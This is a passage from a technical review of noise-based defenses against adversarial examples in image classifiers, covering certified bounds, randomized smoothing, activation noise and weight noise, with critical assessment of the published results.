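For a very accurate classifier, the total variation bound is about twenty times the largest possible damage. At a clean error of 17.6%, which is typical of CIFAR-10 networks with strong noise, it is within about three percentage points of the best possible bound.

A further version of the Rényi bound is additive and uses the entropy $H$ of the label probabilities, which is 0 when every draw gives the same label:

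$$R_\epsilon(\mathbf{h}) - R_0(\mathbf{h}) \le 1 - e^{-D_1}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[e^{-H(\mathbf{h}(x))}\right].$$

With Gaussian noise, $D_1$ is $\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The bound based on $D_1$ can be lower than the total variation bound only if the attack's norm is below about $0.96\sigma$ and the predicted labels seldom vary under the noise.

The preprint by Pinot and colleagues mistakenly states the theorem's Rényi result with $\sigma$ in the denominator, although the proof gives $\sigma^2$. The journal version repeats the error, which does not affect the total variation result.

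### The guarantee on CIFAR-10

Pinot and colleagues trained wide residual networks with Gaussian noise added to the images and also added noise at prediction, using one draw per image. They report a clean accuracy of over 0.82 and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against L2 attacks of length 0.5.

More noise strengthens the guarantee but lowers clean accuracy, so the headline figures for the two are of little use unless they describe the same network. The 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues reports clean accuracies of 95.8% without noise, 87.6% with noise of 0.32 and 82.4% with noise of 0.5. At 0.5, subtracting the bound of 0.383 from the clean accuracy leaves a guaranteed accuracy of 44.1%. At 0.32, the guaranteed accuracy is 31%. Both headline figures therefore fit a noise level of 0.5.

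The missing percentage point may come from rounding or from the slip. The plotted guarantee uses the lower of the total variation and entropy limits. At this point the correct entropy limit is at least 0.393, so it can't improve on the total variation limit of 0.383. With $\sigma$ in place of $\sigma^2$, the entropy limit could be as low as 0.221. The Neyman-Pearson bound would have justified a guarantee of 47.2% for the same network.

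The pixel values here run from −1 to 1, which makes every distance twice as large as on the usual scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale, the noise level and the budget are both 0.25. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, the total variation bound guarantees this network an accuracy of only 14%.

Pinot and colleagues also attacked the networks, averaging gradients over 80 noise draws per step. Under 20 steps of PGD, with a budget close to 8/255 on the usual scale, the network with noise of 0.5 kept 58.7% accuracy, against 45.6% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The attack was evidently weak, because their undefended network kept 38.4% under 20-step PGD, whereas the one in Stalder and colleagues' experiments kept 0.2% after only ten steps. Pinot and colleagues expected lower accuracy with many more draws, but added that it could never fall below the proven bound, which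 is zero for this L-infinity budget.

The overlap argument also limits how much the error on new images can exceed the error on the training set. Write $T$ for the total variation limit, $n$ for the number of training images and $K$ for the number of classes, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ needed to cover the training images. With probability at least $1-\nu$, according to Pinot and colleagues, the difference is at most

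$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{NK}{n}} + T\right) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\nu)}{2n}}.$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, $N$ can grow like $(1/\epsilon)^d$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and $T = 0.383$, the expression is below 1 only if fewer than 70 balls of radius 0.5 cover all the images. Two images that differ by 0.02 in every pixel value are too far apart to share a ball. By the paper's own account, the bound is "too large to give any meaningful insight" in the worst case.

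### From random answers to the most probable label

Randomized smoothing returns the label that the classifier is most likely to predict when noise is added to the input. It guarantees that no attack within a certified radius changes this label.

The total variation bound gives such a radius directly. If an attack can change each label's probability by at most $T$, the top label stays the same if it leads the runner-up by more than $2T$. With two classes, this means its probability must exceed $0.5 + T$.

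Lecuyer and colleagues had already derived a guarantee for PixelDP from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record can affect published statistics. Their noise ensures that any event's probability under attack is at most $e^\kappa$ times its probability on the clean input, plus a small constant $\gamma$. With Gaussian input noise they set $\kappa = (\epsilon/\sigma)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\gamma)}$, which holds only for $\kappa$ up to 1. They certify a label if its expected score exceeds $e^{2\kappa}$ times the runner-up's expected score, plus $(1+e^\kappa)\gamma$.

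Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the Neyman-Pearson argument instead. If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the label can't change within an L2 radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With two classes, or if the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, the radius becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the distance at which the worst-case probability of the top label falls to one half. The radius is provably the largest that is valid for every base classifier with the same two probabilities.

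For two classes and noise of 0.5, the three conditions require the following probability for the top label, treating each draw's label as a score of 0 or 1:

| Certified L2 radius | Lecuyer and colleagues | Total variation | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.956 | 0.697 | 0.691 |
| 0.5 | impossible | 0.883 | 0.841 |
| 1 | impossible | impossible | 0.977 |

Even if every draw gave the same label, the privacy condition would certify a radius of at most about $0.57\sigma$ and the total variation bound at most $1.35\sigma$, whereas the radius of Cohen and colleagues has no upper limit.

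### Certifying an image by sampling

Certification estimates $p_A$ from random draws. The usual procedure, as Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
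3. Compute a lower limit for its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the radius formula. Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh copies in step 2 keep the choice of label from biasing the estimate.

The number of draws limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 draws agree, the lower limit is about 0.99993 and the radius is $3.81\sigma$. The maximum is $2.46\sigma$ with 1,000 draws and only $4.35\sigma$ with a million. Large radii therefore need strong noise, which makes the image harder to classify. In the CIFAR-10 results that Dhar and colleagues list for ordinary smoothing, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the share of correct labels from 75.3% to 65.2%. However, certified accuracy (the share of images both correct and certified to a given radius) rises from 26.1% to 32.4% at a radius of 0.75, and from zero to 23.2% at a radius of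 1.

Certifying an image this way takes a lot of computation. Dhar and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, takes 4.62 milliseconds to process an ImageNet image. At that speed, 100,000 passes run one after another would take nearly eight minutes per image. Dhar and colleagues certify only every fifth CIFAR-10 test image and every hundredth ImageNet one. The average bound of Pinot and colleagues needs only the classifier's accuracy over a test set, but it doesn't certify any individual image.

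### When training on noisy images helps

The certified radius is large only if the base classifier labels most noisy copies correctly, so designers usually train it on noisy images, which also penalizes steep slopes in the classifier. But Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved for two classes that noisy training is not guaranteed to improve the smoothed classifier without further assumptions about the data. They also characterized distributions for which it does help.

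Training the base classifier with noise can make the smoothed classifier less accurate. Suppose 90% of the inputs are the number 0 and belong to class A, while 10% are the number 1 and belong to class B. With noise of standard deviation 1, the classifier with the lowest error on noisy inputs predicts B only above about 2.7, because even a noisy input of 1.5 is more likely to come from class A. The smoothed classifier has the same threshold, so it gets every B wrong. A base classifier trained without noise could put the threshold at 0.5. It would make more errors on noisy inputs, but its smoothed version would get both classes right, with a certified radius of 0.5.

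Noisy training minimizes errors on individual noisy copies of an input, whereas smoothing requires the classifier to be correct on a majority of the noisy copies of each input. Accuracy on single copies therefore predicts the accuracy of the majority vote only imperfectly. For photographs the two goals often agree, because natural images of different classes are usually far apart compared with the noise along any one direction.

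### Noise after the first layers

If the noise enters after some layers, the attacker's change has already passed through those layers. What matters then is the distance between the clean and attacked activations at the point where the noise enters. Let $f$ be the layers before the noise. Pinot and colleagues define its sensitivity as

$$\Delta_\epsilon(f) = \sup_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon} \|f(x)-f(x')\|_2,$$

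the largest change in the activations that an attack within the budget can cause. Replacing $\epsilon$ by $\Delta_\epsilon(f)$ in the formulas gives the guarantee for noise at that layer. The later layers don't matter, however steep they are, because the data processing inequality covers them.

In the two-pixel network, the first layer stretches some changes threefold. The attack on the cat image has a length of 0.085 but moves the activations by 0.255. Noise of 0.05 on the activations therefore guarantees only that accuracy falls by at most 0.99, compared with 0.60 for the same noise on the input. The activation noise would have to be 0.15 to give the same guarantee as the input noise.

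A linear layer can stretch a change in its input, measured in L2, by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is 3 in the toy network. Multiplying these values across several layers gives a valid but often very loose upper bound. Ten layers that each stretch a change by up to 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no real perturbation is stretched nearly that much. Shrinking the weights before the noise isn't enough on its own, because it also brings the activations of different classes closer together.

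Lecuyer and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by adding the noise early in the network, where it is easy to compute how much the preceding layers can stretch a change in the input, and by constraining the weights of those layers. For ImageNet, they put a small noisy autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee covers the combined system without requiring any bound on the classifier's own layers.

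### HyCAS: noise in every block

HyCAS, Dhar and colleagues' defense, instead tries to control how much the network stretches a change at every stage. It replaces each convolution with three parallel branches: an ordinary convolution, one with random filters, and one that first removes fine detail from the image. Each branch rescales its weights so that it doesn't lengthen a change. It then multiplies its output by a random mask with entries between 0 and 1 and adds the result back, which can at most double a change. A weighted average combines the branches.

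The guarantee uses class scores averaged over the network's internal noise. If the network amplifies any change to its input by at most a factor of 2, an attack of length $r$ can lower the top score by at most $2r$ and raise the runner-up by at most $2r$. The label therefore cannot change while $r$ is less than one quarter of the gap between the two scores. This argument relies on the limit on amplification and would work equally well without noise.

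HyCAS also works with ordinary smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The strongest competitor in this comparison is adaptive randomized smoothing, which adds noise in several steps.

| Method | Input noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.25 | 75.3% | 26.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.5 | 65.2% | 32.4% | 23.2% | 0% |
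| Adaptive smoothing | 0.5 | 78.4% | 38.9% | 31.8% | 8.47% |
| HyCAS | 0.25 | 85.4% | 44.3% | 36.5% | 8.52% |
| HyCAS | 0.5 | 80.7% | 44.3% | 36.8% | 12.5% |

Dhar and colleagues report that HyCAS improves certified accuracy on chest X-rays by up to about 7.3 percentage points over earlier methods. It needs about 15 times as much computation per prediction as the ordinary network.

The proof is incomplete, which makes the larger radii doubtful. With input noise of 0.25 and 100,000 draws, smoothing can't certify a radius above 0.95, so the 8.52% at radius 2 must come from the score-gap argument. That argument requires the whole network to stretch a change in its input by a factor of at most 2, but the paper proves this limit only for a single block. Ten consecutive blocks could stretch a change by a factor of 1,024. The training procedure compensates by shrinking the last layer, but this shrinks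 the gap between the scores by the same factor. After ten blocks, an original gap of 8 would certify a radius of only 0.004.

The proof also assumes that the random masks don't depend on the image. In the detailed design, however, the network computes them partly from the image's activations and then adds noise. An attacker could therefore change the masks as well as the values they multiply, and the proof doesn't bound the effect of changing the masks.

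The certification algorithm can also certify a radius within which its own answer changes. It computes one radius for the smoothed classifier and another from the score gap, then returns the label with the larger radius, but each radius is valid only for its own classifier. Suppose smoothing gives "cat" with a radius of 0.6 and the score gap gives "dog" with a radius of 0.3, so the algorithm returns "cat" and 0.6. An attack of length 0.5 could reduce the first radius to 0.1 and increase the second to 0.8. The algorithm would then return "dog", even though the attack is within the radius it certified for "cat".

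The ImageNet comparison also understates the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, Dhar and colleagues list it as zero with noise of 0.25 and 36.8% with noise of 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues had reported 49%. HyCAS reaches 55.6% at that radius, about seven points above the figure from Cohen and colleagues.

On chest X-rays, HyCAS has 89.5% clean accuracy and 86.9% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, while an adversarially trained network falls from 89.1% to 74.2%. The attack settings give reason for caution about this result. Dhar and colleagues list a step size of 20/255, two and a half times the budget, so a single step can push a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. They also describe keeping the internal noise fixed while generating the adversarial examples and drawing new noise for each test image, which makes the attack easier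 to withstand than one averaged over many draws.

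## Noise added to the activations

Pixel values have a fixed range, but training determines how large a hidden layer's activations are. A network can therefore learn activations so large that the noise added to them has little effect. Designers have dealt with this by fixing the noise level, tying it to the activations or training it.

### From the hidden layer to the scores

Let $h = f(x)$ be the activations at the point where the noise enters. Let $m(h)$ be the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For small noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ per activation,

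$$m(h+z) \approx m(h) + \nabla m(h)^\top z.$$

If the noise is Gaussian, the last term has standard deviation $\sigma\|\nabla m\|_2$, so the network answers correctly on about $\Phi\big(m/(\sigma\|\nabla m\|_2)\big)$ of the draws. If several layers receive independent noise, the variances they contribute add up.

If the weights and biases just before the noise are multiplied by 10 and the weights just after it are divided by 10, the network without noise computes the same function as before, because ReLU passes the factor through unchanged. But $\nabla m$ becomes a tenth as long, and the noise has a tenth of its former effect.

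With activation noise of 0.1, the two-pixel network labels the clean image "cat" on 98% of draws and the attacked image "cat" on 34%. If the first layer's weights were ten times as large, the base classifier's labels would not change, but the noise would almost never alter them. The network would label the attacked image "cat" on about one draw in 90,000.

Training with noise pushes a network toward larger activations, because they lower the average loss under noise. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, counteracts this. The guarantees in the previous section already account for the effect, since the sensitivity of the layers before the noise grows by the same factor as the activations. But the noise level alone is a poor measure of how strongly the noise affects the network.

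Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the standard deviation of each layer's inputs as a guide when setting the noise level. They also found that once the noise reaches about the standard deviation of the values it perturbs, a network must be trained with noise to achieve any reasonable accuracy.

### Fixed noise before every convolution

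Liu and colleagues kept the noise level fixed. Their random self-ensemble replaces the input $a$ of each convolution layer with $a + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian. In the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, its standard deviation is 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before the others. Training minimizes the loss averaged over the noise, and prediction averages the class probabilities from several draws. Jensen's inequality gives $-\log \mathbb{E}\,p_y \le \mathbb{E}[-\log p_y]$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class on one draw. Training therefore minimizes an upper bound on the loss of the averaged classifier.

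Liu and colleagues tested the design with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. It searches for the image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(m(x'), -\kappa\big),$$

where $m(x')$ is the margin of the correct class. A larger $c$ makes the attack accept larger changes to the image, and a larger $\kappa$ makes it continue past the decision boundary until the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. The version that Liu and colleagues ran took the randomization into account.

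| CIFAR-10 network | $c = 0.01$ | $c = 0.03$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.4% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Best competitor in the table | 75.1% | 47.9% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Random self-ensemble | 90.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% | 34.8% |

The competing defense in the middle row trains on slightly noisy images and caps its activations. Adversarial training with PGD, the strongest alternative at the time, appears only in a separate comparison, where it did slightly better than random self-ensemble but took about ten times as long to train. Li and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on random self-ensemble, later found the two methods about equal on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that DIGN also uses, did better than both under strong attacks.

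Comparing networks at the same $c$ is also imprecise, because the attack changes the image by different amounts on different networks. At $c = 0.4$, Dziedzic and Krishnan measured an average L2 change of 0.63 against random self-ensemble and 0.57 against an adversarially trained network.

Averaging 50 draws instead of using one raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points under weaker attacks, and most of the gain in clean accuracy came from the first ten draws. Once $c$ exceeded 1, averaging made accuracy worse. The same happened in the one-dimensional example, because combining draws that are mostly wrong removes the occasional correct answer. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that averaging is unsuitable for gaining robustness because it magnifies the errors of a weak predictor.

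They also attacked random self-ensemble with PGD and EOT. Averaging ten draws per step lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had a diminishing effect. In their view, the design obfuscates its gradients, and averaging only partly overcomes this. Random self-ensemble held up better than random resizing, which collapsed, but diminishing returns alone don't show that the attack had converged.

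### Which layers, and what kind of noise

Random self-ensemble adds noise before every convolution layer. Dziedzic and Krishnan compared this with adding noise before only some of the layers. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, noise before all the layers gave more robustness than noise of 0.2 or 0.3 before the first layer alone, or noise of 0.1 before the inner layers alone. The comparison doesn't hold the total effect of the noise constant, so some of the advantage may come from having more noise overall.

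Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave similar robustness when added inside the network. This is to be expected because a later unit adds up many independent noise values, and such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual values, as long as a few of them don't dominate. The effect of the noise then depends almost entirely on its variance.

Dziedzic and Krishnan found the same for changes to the input, including three deterministic ones (fewer colors and two kinds of image compression). When the attacker didn't know about the defense, each of the six methods restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to about 85% at its best setting. The similarity between the methods helps the attacker, because images built to survive Laplace noise also reduced accuracy to between 3% and 39% under the other five, even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use. With unlimited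 adaptive steps, the attack could reduce accuracy to zero.

Unlike those networks, random self-ensemble was trained with the change it applied at prediction. Perturbations made for an ordinary network didn't fool it. It was less robust than adversarial training against PGD but more robust against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone against both attacks, on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of photographed house numbers.

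### Pruning in proportion to size

The stochastic activation pruning of Dhillon and colleagues ties the randomness to the activations themselves. In a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it gives each one the probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

and draws $r$ times with replacement. It sets activations that never came up to zero and divides the others by their chance of coming up at least once, $1-(1-p_j)^r$. This keeps the expected value of every activation unchanged.

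For the clean two-pixel image, the activations 0.65 and 0.35 add up to 1, so they are also the probabilities of being picked on each draw. With two draws, the first activation is kept with probability 0.88 and becomes 0.74, and the second is kept with probability 0.58 and becomes 0.61. The network outputs "dog" only if both draws pick the second activation, which happens 12% of the time. For the attacked image, it outputs "cat" 22% of the time.

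Multiplying all activations by 10 doesn't change the pruning probabilities, so larger activations don't reduce the relative effect of this kind of noise. Dhillon and colleagues also pruned finished networks without retraining them, so the networks could not have adapted to the noise anyway.

The number of samples drawn in each layer equaled its number of activations. The iterative attack changed each pixel by one color level at a time, so it took only four steps at the largest budget below. When the attack used the pruned network's gradients, it averaged them over ten draws at each step.

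| Budget, in steps of 1/255 | No defense | Pruned, attack uses the pruned network | Pruned, attack uses the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

In the last two columns, an attacker who ignored the pruning did far more damage than one who took it into account, so the attack that accounted for pruning can't have been close to the best available. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to the noise in attacks on the pruned network and the amount of computation they require.

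Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten draws per step, but ran the attack until it converged and fixed a numerical fault. When an activation is tiny, its chance of survival is close to zero, and dividing by that chance makes the gradients explode. With both changes, accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The original test had left 76.7% at 4/255, which is slightly more than 0.015. Their base network was larger and more accurate than the original one, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 68 points.

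The numerical fault may also help explain why pruning worked in the original paper when other kinds of noise did not, a question Dhillon and colleagues left open. They had tried adding Gaussian noise to the activations or weights of the same finished network, or multiplying them by random factors, but none of these gave any robustness. Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't make gradients explode, so the attack worked properly against it from the start.

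### Pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise side by side

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares three kinds of activation noise with its own method, random switching. This method replaces a block of layers with up to 30 separately trained copies and picks one at random for each prediction. Two blocks with 30 copies each give 900 possible networks, so the method is a randomized ensemble rather than noise injection. The table gives the standard deviation of the attacker's gradient across draws and the share of PGD attacks that failed, averaged over several budgets.

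| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Spread of the gradient | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2% |
| Activation pruning | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| Random switching, 30 copies per block | 0.80 | 69.7% |

Defenses with more variable gradients resisted the attack better. This would happen if the noise draws had different weaknesses, but also if variable gradients merely slowed the attack down.

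At 8/255, PGD succeeded every time against pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise. Averaging ten draws helped the attacker only a little, as did switching off the noise while building the perturbation. The result with the noise off suggests that noisy versions of a network share most of its weaknesses, so the base network is a good substitute for them when building an attack. Random switching has no base network, and attacking a single fixed path through it worked less well than an ordinary attack.

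Gaussian noise and pruning failed completely at 8/255 in this comparison, but Wang and colleagues tested only very mild versions of both. They used noise levels ten times lower than those of random self-ensemble, because the original levels cut clean accuracy to 60% on this smaller network. They also pruned only between two late layers, which changed clean accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points.

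The attack used to test random switching may have been too weak. Wang and colleagues list a PGD step size of 0.1, while the budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. If both numbers use the same pixel scale, a single step crosses the whole allowed range, and PGD's steps can't average out the randomness. The 51.1% success rate against random switching could rise considerably with smaller steps.

### Training the noise level

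Setting the noise by hand for each layer takes trial and error, so it is natural to train it along with the weights. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, give every activation its own noise level $\theta$. The output of layer $l$ becomes

$$f_l(X_l, W_l) + \theta_l \cdot \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Training that minimizes only the classification loss shrinks $\theta$ toward zero, because noise makes clean images harder to classify. Parametric noise injection, an earlier method with trainable noise on activations or weights, has this problem. Dziedzic and Krishnan also encountered it when they tried to train the noise in random self-ensemble.

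Jeddi and colleagues add a reward for noise to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} + \gamma\,g(\theta), \qquad g(\theta) = -\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}.$$

The upward push on $\theta$ is $\gamma/(2\tau\sqrt{\theta})$. It is ten times as strong at $\theta = 0.01$ as at $\theta = 1$, so it mainly prevents small noise from vanishing. The number $\tau$ is a harmonic sum that grows slowly over training, which weakens the push and lets the noise settle. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data) without noise, training alternates between updating the weights with the noise levels fixed and updating the noise levels with the weights fixed. The method uses PGD adversarial training throughout.

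The reward depends on the absolute noise level, so it doesn't rule out the problem described at the start of this section. If the weights before the noise grow, the noise can have little effect even when $\theta$ is large. Only the ordinary limits on weight growth prevent this.

On CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues report these accuracies for an 18-layer residual network under seven steps of PGD at 8/255:

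| Training method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 43.9% |
| Parametric noise injection | 87.2% | 49.4% |
| Learn2Perturb, noise levels follow the reward only | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Learn2Perturb | 85.3% | 56.1% |

Letting the classification loss help set the noise levels improved both columns, so the gain does not come simply from more noise. The results for the smaller networks are less reliable because the same figure, 54.62% with a standard deviation of 0.06, appears six times, for two methods on three networks. This is probably a copying error.

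When the attack averaged 80 noise draws per step, Learn2Perturb kept 53.3% accuracy and parametric noise injection kept 48.7%. The small drop suggests that a shortage of draws was not the attack's main weakness. But the attack used only seven steps, while Carlini and colleagues recommend hundreds, so plotting accuracy against the number of steps would be more informative than adding draws.

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy and the adversarially trained network 0%. The attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, so it can eventually fool any deterministic network. With $\kappa = 0$ it stops just past the decision boundary, and fresh noise often moves the image back across. With $\kappa = 5$, which pushes the image further into the wrong region, Learn2Perturb's accuracy fell to 34.8%, so much of the 83.6% reflected where the attack stopped.

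Jeddi and colleagues also report that their method passes all five tests for gradient obfuscation, and conclude that it doesn't obfuscate gradients. Popovic and colleagues reject this inference.

### Noise shaped like an attack

The methods above draw the noise on each activation independently. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, from June 2026, tests whether correlated noise works better. The idea comes from the cortex, where neurons' responses to a repeated stimulus vary together in structured ways.

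The main experiments use Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. The network has three convolution layers and three fully connected ones, and uses tanh, which squeezes activations into the range from −1 to 1, in place of ReLU. The researchers construct the noise as follows:

1. They train the network normally.
2. They attack the training images and record how much each attack changes the activations at the second convolution layer, $\Delta = x'_L - x_L$.
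3. They compute the covariance matrix of these changes, which shows how far each activation moves and which ones move together.
4. They rescale the matrix so that the average variance per activation has a chosen value, 2.0 in the main attack experiments.
5. They freeze the layers up to the noisy one and retrain the later layers on clean images, with Gaussian noise of that covariance. The noise stays on at prediction.

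One comparison version keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which gives each activation its own noise level without correlations. Another, called "identity", adds independent noise with the same variance to every activation. Both have the same average variance as the full matrix. Freezing the early layers fixes the size of the activations, so the network can't make the noise relatively smaller by enlarging them. The noise is very strong, with an average standard deviation of about 1.4 on values that tanh keeps between −1 and 1.

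A short calculation shows why the shape could matter. Suppose a later unit computes $w^\top h$. Noise with covariance $C = a\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta)$ gives its output the extra variance

$$w^\top C\,w = a\,\mathrm{Var}(w^\top \Delta),$$

which is proportional to the variance of the change that attacks cause in that unit. Retraining the unit to tolerate the noise therefore also makes it respond less to attacks, although no attacked image enters the retraining. Identity noise adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ instead, so it discourages useful and vulnerable directions equally.

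The method needs a layer with more dimensions than it takes to separate the classes. In the two-pixel network, attacks on cats lower the first activation and raise the second, and attacks on dogs do the reverse. Noise shaped to match these attacks would point straight across the boundary between the classes, and would double the variance of the margin compared with identity noise of the same total variance. Stronger noise reduced clean accuracy in the real network too, and the researchers think this means they haven't found the ideal shape.

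### What the structured noise achieved

The main attack was AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack. The study gives two inconsistent sets of figures for it, so the table shows both.

| Attack and budget | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, 0.166, from the text | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| AutoPGD, 0.16, from the results table | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
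| PGD, 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| One gradient step, 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Square, 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

A slightly larger budget can't raise accuracy from 0.33 to 0.55. Elsewhere the paper reports accuracies of 0.54, 0.37 and 0.26 for the three kinds of noise at a budget of 0.10, and about 0.25 for full covariance at a budget of 0.18. The first row therefore probably belongs to a budget near 0.10. The methods rank in the same order in every row, but at a budget of 0.16 the best method's accuracy is closer to a third than a half.

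The advantage also depends on the layer. With noise at the first convolution layer and a budget of 0.10, diagonal noise reached 0.56, compared with 0.50 for identity noise and 0.49 for full-covariance noise. Noise worked less well in the fully connected layers than in the convolution layers.

The attack used to measure the covariance mattered little. The researchers replaced the attacked training images with images with plain Gaussian noise added, and measured the covariance of the resulting changes. With this covariance, accuracy against AutoPGD was 0.69 instead of 0.72 at a budget of 0.04, and 0.33 instead of 0.25 at 0.18.

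This makes the method look closer to input noise than its description suggests. If the early layers were linear with matrix $W$, Gaussian noise on the image would reach the hidden layer with covariance $\sigma^2 WW^\top$, which is the covariance this variant measures. Tanh and pooling make the match inexact, and the method averages over images and rescales the result. Still, some of the benefit of structured noise may come from its similarity to input noise that has passed through the early layers. In a direct comparison, input noise protected better at low to medium budgets, and structured noise protected better at high ones.

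### Protection or a weaker attack?

The study doesn't mention averaging gradients over noise draws or specify whether the attacker computed them on the noisy network or the original one. With noise this strong, the gradient from a single draw could be a poor estimate of the right attack direction. Full-covariance noise is largest in the directions that matter most to an attack, so it could disturb the gradients more than identity noise of the same average variance. The ranking under AutoPGD might then partly reflect how much each kind of noise disrupts the attacker's gradients.

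Results under Square, an attack that needs no gradients, provide some evidence on this. At a budget of 0.16, full covariance noise beat diagonal noise by 4 points under Square, compared with 25 under AutoPGD, and beat identity noise by 16 points, compared with 29. At lower budgets, the simpler kinds of noise did better.

Either disturbed gradients or the weakness of the Square attack could explain the shrinking lead. Square left the identity-noise network at 0.59, where AutoPGD left it at 0.04, so Square missed most of the damaging perturbations. An attack that misses so many gives similar scores to less robust and more robust networks. Square also has to compare noisy class scores, as it did against DIGN. It alters square patches of the image, which may move the activations differently from gradient attacks. Consistent with this, noise modeled on Square protected less well against large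 gradient attacks than noise modeled on those attacks.

Image changes that involve no attacker provide better evidence of a real effect. With noise modeled on motion blur, accuracy on strongly blurred images was 0.64, compared with 0.29 for diagonal and identity noise and 0.30 without noise. For rotated images it was 0.63, compared with 0.28 to 0.31. Blurring and rotation don't use the network's gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain these gains. The gains show that retraining with correlated noise can make a network insensitive to chosen directions. However, noise modeled on one kind of change seldom helped against another.

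Attacking the retrained network with gradients averaged over many draws would show how much of this also holds for adversarial examples. Repeating the attack with the noise switched off would show how much of the protection comes from the retrained weights. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers added the noise after the first block of a vision transformer, with four training runs per setting. Full covariance again did best at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, using the noise level that worked best for each budget.

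On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary adversarial training was still stronger. Under PGD with a budget of 0.10, its accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.57 for full-covariance noise. Its predictions are deterministic, so randomness could not have weakened the attack.

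## Noise added to the weights

Weight noise alters the network's parameters, so each draw changes how the network responds to every image, whereas input and activation noise disturb the computation for a particular image.

### Boundaries that tilt and bend

The two-pixel base classifier outputs "cat" whenever the left pixel is brighter than the right one. Its decision boundary is the line where the two pixels are equally bright. Input noise shifts this line without turning it. If weight noise raises the first unit's weight from 2 to 2.2, the boundary becomes the line where the right pixel is about 1.07 times as bright as the left. This line still passes through the all-black image but has a different slope.

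With noise of 0.2 on each first-layer weight, the toy network classifies the clean image as "cat" on about 93% of draws and the attacked one on 38%. Input noise of 0.05 gave almost the same figures, 92% and 39%. The two kinds of noise differ when both pixels of the clean image are dimmed to a tenth of their brightness. Input noise is then large compared with the difference between the pixels, and the network outputs "cat" on only about 55% of draws. The effect of weight noise shrinks in proportion to the pixel values, so the figure stays at 93%.

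In a deeper network, weight noise can also bend the boundary. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet where some unit switches between zero and a positive output. Weight noise tilts these pieces by different amounts and moves the places where they meet, whereas input noise shifts the whole boundary by the same amount.

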